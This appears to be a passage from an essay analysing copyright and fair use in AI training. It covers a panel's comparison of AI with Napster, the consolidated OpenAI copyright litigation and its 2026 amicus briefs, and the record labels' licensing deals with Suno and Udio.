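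*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, defends training on copyrighted works by pointing to its history. University researchers began the practice, and the article argues that companies' use is transformative because they share the researchers' purpose of developing new AI. The history shows that training began as research, not as a way to avoid licences. But the same copying can be fair at one institution and unfair at another. In the keynote, Samuelson recalls that one court let government librarians photocopy journal articles for researchers, and that a later court ruled against researchers at the oil company Texaco who photocopied articles without paying.

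### Bridy's case against the Napster comparison

Bridy, a former law professor, gave the 2025 panel three reasons to distrust the comparison with file sharing. First, file sharing never had a convincing fair use defence, whereas the June rulings supported one for AI training. Second, file sharing distributed existing recordings more efficiently, but generative AI lets people make new things, which is closer to the constitutional purpose of copyright. Third, file sharing was an application with one narrow use, while AI is a general-purpose technology that will support many thousands of applications. The argument is careful, but it is partly a litigant's case, because Bridy also works on Google's defence in generative AI lawsuits.

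The point about fair use is the best supported of the three, at least when the outputs do not infringe. Howie Singer, a former Warner Music executive who now advises the RIAA, replied that two favourable rulings out of about 50 pending cases settled little. He recalled that the labels had lost several file-sharing cases before the Supreme Court ruled against Grokster in 2005. Bridy answered that they had beaten Napster right away. Both are correct, since Grokster's decentralised design had protected it in the lower courts. Bill Rosenblatt, the moderator, had counted eleven years from Napster's launch to the court-ordered closure of LimeWire, the last of the big file-sharing services. That was the shortest such period for any music technology he examined.

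Singer also mentioned Warner Bros.' lawsuit against Midjourney, which includes pictures of Batman that the model produced. Bridy accepted that infringing outputs may matter legally and added that some of the news publishers' cases against OpenAI involve them too.

Bobby Rosenbloum, a lawyer who negotiates music licences for digital services, agreed with Bridy that AI is different, but he argued that it threatens content itself, whereas earlier inventions threatened the way music or film reached its audience. This weakens Bridy's second point, because the new things people make with AI may compete with the works used to train it. In Turkewitz's 2018 essay, the guitarist Marc Ribot had accepted that musicians might have to give way to better production technology. Few people then expected such technology to need copies of the musicians' own recordings.

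Streaming makes the competition unusually direct. Rosenbloum explained that most services divide a pool of money according to how often people play each track, so plays of a machine-made track reduce what the others earn. CD sales were not pooled this way. Gary Greenstein, who worked for the RIAA during the Napster case and now represents digital services, pointed out that a shrewd label can write its contract so that AI tracks do not count when the service calculates the label's share. The parties then have to agree on how much AI a track can contain before it is excluded.

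Bridy's third point, that AI is a general-purpose technology, is a good argument against shutting a model down but less persuasive as a defence of the copying. Napster and YouTube faced claims over what their users copied, and a service with many lawful uses has some protection against such claims. AI developers make the training copies themselves, and the safe harbour for users' uploads does not cover them, so the developers depend much more heavily on fair use than YouTube did.

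### The OpenAI case and the briefs of 2026

The largest test is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, traces it to two complaints from 2023, one by the Authors Guild against OpenAI and one by the New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases were brought together in Stein's court. The publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. They had finished their written arguments by November 24, when the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) said the court would next schedule a hearing.

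Part of the dispute is about consent. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that the publishers deny giving an implied licence, which is permission a court infers from an owner's conduct. If putting an article on the open web implied permission to train on it, developers would have consent without asking for it. The publishers also object to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up articles to answer a user's question. This use is harder to defend than training because the answer may save the reader a visit to the newspaper's site.

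The US Justice Department supported OpenAI in a statement to the court. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs* (2026) quotes the department's argument that rules which make AI much harder to develop threaten national security and help foreign rivals. The department also argued that only the largest technology companies could afford licences, and that the fees would go disproportionately to old media companies with large archives. Its concern about competition is reasonable, although the defendants in this case, OpenAI and Microsoft, could afford to pay. The national security argument does not obviously fit any of the four fair use factors. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt, called the department's legal analysis correct but told readers to be sceptical of its motives.

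The Electronic Frontier Foundation made the case by listing earlier "copyright panics" in *EFF to Courts* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), from John Philip Sousa's warning in 1906 that the player piano and gramophone would destroy composition to Hollywood's campaign against the video recorder. The list shows that copyright owners often exaggerate, but it leaves out Napster, after which record labels' income fell for years.

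The foundation's argument against market dilution, which Walled Culture also quotes, is stronger. Copyright does not protect an author from competitors who write their own books in the same genre, and the foundation fears that copyright owners would gain a veto over works that copy nothing of theirs. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026) makes the related point, for the Authors Alliance, a group of writers who favour fair use, that a rule courts adopt for AI will not stay confined to AI. Chhabria's theory partly avoids the foundation's objection, because it applies only when someone has copied the plaintiff's work. But it would still make the lawfulness of that copying depend on competition that copyright normally permits. Sag's brief takes a middle position. It argues that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harm, but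 accepts that indirect substitution may count in some cases.

The Copyright Alliance denies that training is transformative and adds that a transformative purpose would not settle whether it is fair use. It argues that the Supreme Court's Warhol ruling undermined the older decisions on which OpenAI relies. It also tries to distinguish Google Books, a Second Circuit decision that Stein has to follow. The comparison favours OpenAI on copying for analysis, but it favours the publishers on substitution because Google showed scattered snippets, while a chatbot can write a full answer.

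The two sides also disagree about whether anyone could get permission on the scale that training requires. The Copyright Alliance says that a robust market in training licences already exists. Sag replies that licensing at internet scale is impossible, and that existing deals may only buy access or avoid a lawsuit. Samuelson adds that the argument from lost fees can be circular, because an owner has lost a fee only if the law required a licence. Existing licences weaken Holz's excuse for not asking, at least for large catalogues whose owners are easy to find, but they don't show that a developer could reach the owners of a hundred million images.

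### The record labels' deals with Suno and Udio

Licensing has moved further from the courts to the market in music than in any other field. In June 2024 the RIAA announced lawsuits against Suno and Udio, two services that generate songs from written prompts. The Los Angeles Times' *The RIAA, villain of the Napster era* (2024) quotes RIAA chief executive Mitch Glazier accusing them of exploiting an artist's life's work "without consent or pay". Suno acknowledged in court that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings and called this fair use.

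Some of the labels soon settled. Universal reached a deal with Udio in October 2025, and Warner reached deals with Udio and Suno the following month. Udio agreed to move to a service based on licensed music and to keep users' creations on its platform. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones and to limit downloads to paying customers. Warner said its artists and songwriters could choose whether to allow the use of their names, voices and compositions in new AI songs. Universal and Sony continued their case against Suno when Warner settled.

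Vázquez (2025), a lawyer for Virgin Music in the 1990s, suggests in *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?* that fairer arrangements may follow, as legitimate streaming followed file sharing. The deals do move unlicensed services towards licences, but Napster had to close, and the labels built the new market mainly with other companies. Suno and Udio kept operating, and when they negotiated they already had audiences gained through unlicensed training. That is closer to YouTube's history, although the labels had more leverage this time because the AI companies had no safe harbour and faced large damages if they lost. Singer told the panel that slowing streaming growth in developed markets also gives the labels a reason to make deals, whereas in the mid-1990s the industry was too prosperous to take internet distribution seriously.

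A label can consent to AI training without the agreement of the musicians on its recordings. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* describes a campaign by the American Federation of Musicians, which wants performers to have a say in whether their recordings are used to train AI and to be paid when they are. The union launched the campaign before resuming contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. Warner's promise of a choice over voices and compositions only partly meets this demand, because a session guitarist's playing can help train a model without the guitarist's name or voice appearing anywhere.

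Other artists reject Suno, the deals' main beneficiary. In the letter *Say No to Suno*, Gubitz, Lindvall and colleagues (2026) compare such companies to smash-and-grab thieves and call for stronger legal and technical safeguards. David Lowery, one of the musicians Turkewitz quoted in 2018, signed the letter and is also a class representative in *Isbell v. Suno*, a class action mentioned in The Trichordist's *Gwen Seale Discusses the Streaming Mechanicals Panel at Artist Rights Symposium 5*.

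Even a label that wants to pay its artists fairly has no obvious way to calculate what it owes each one. Rosenbloum told the panel that, according to AI companies, nobody can tell which recordings contributed to a particular output. Payments would have to be based on a rough measure, such as the number of songs licensed or each owner's market share. Greenstein noted that large owners often secure a guaranteed minimum share in streaming deals, which protects them if their popularity falls. Songwriters face a further difficulty because labels and music publishers have never agreed on how to divide a song's value between the recording and the composition. US law offers a compulsory licence for the composition in downloads and audio streaming, but not in AI training, so a developer that wants permission has to negotiate with both the label and the publisher.
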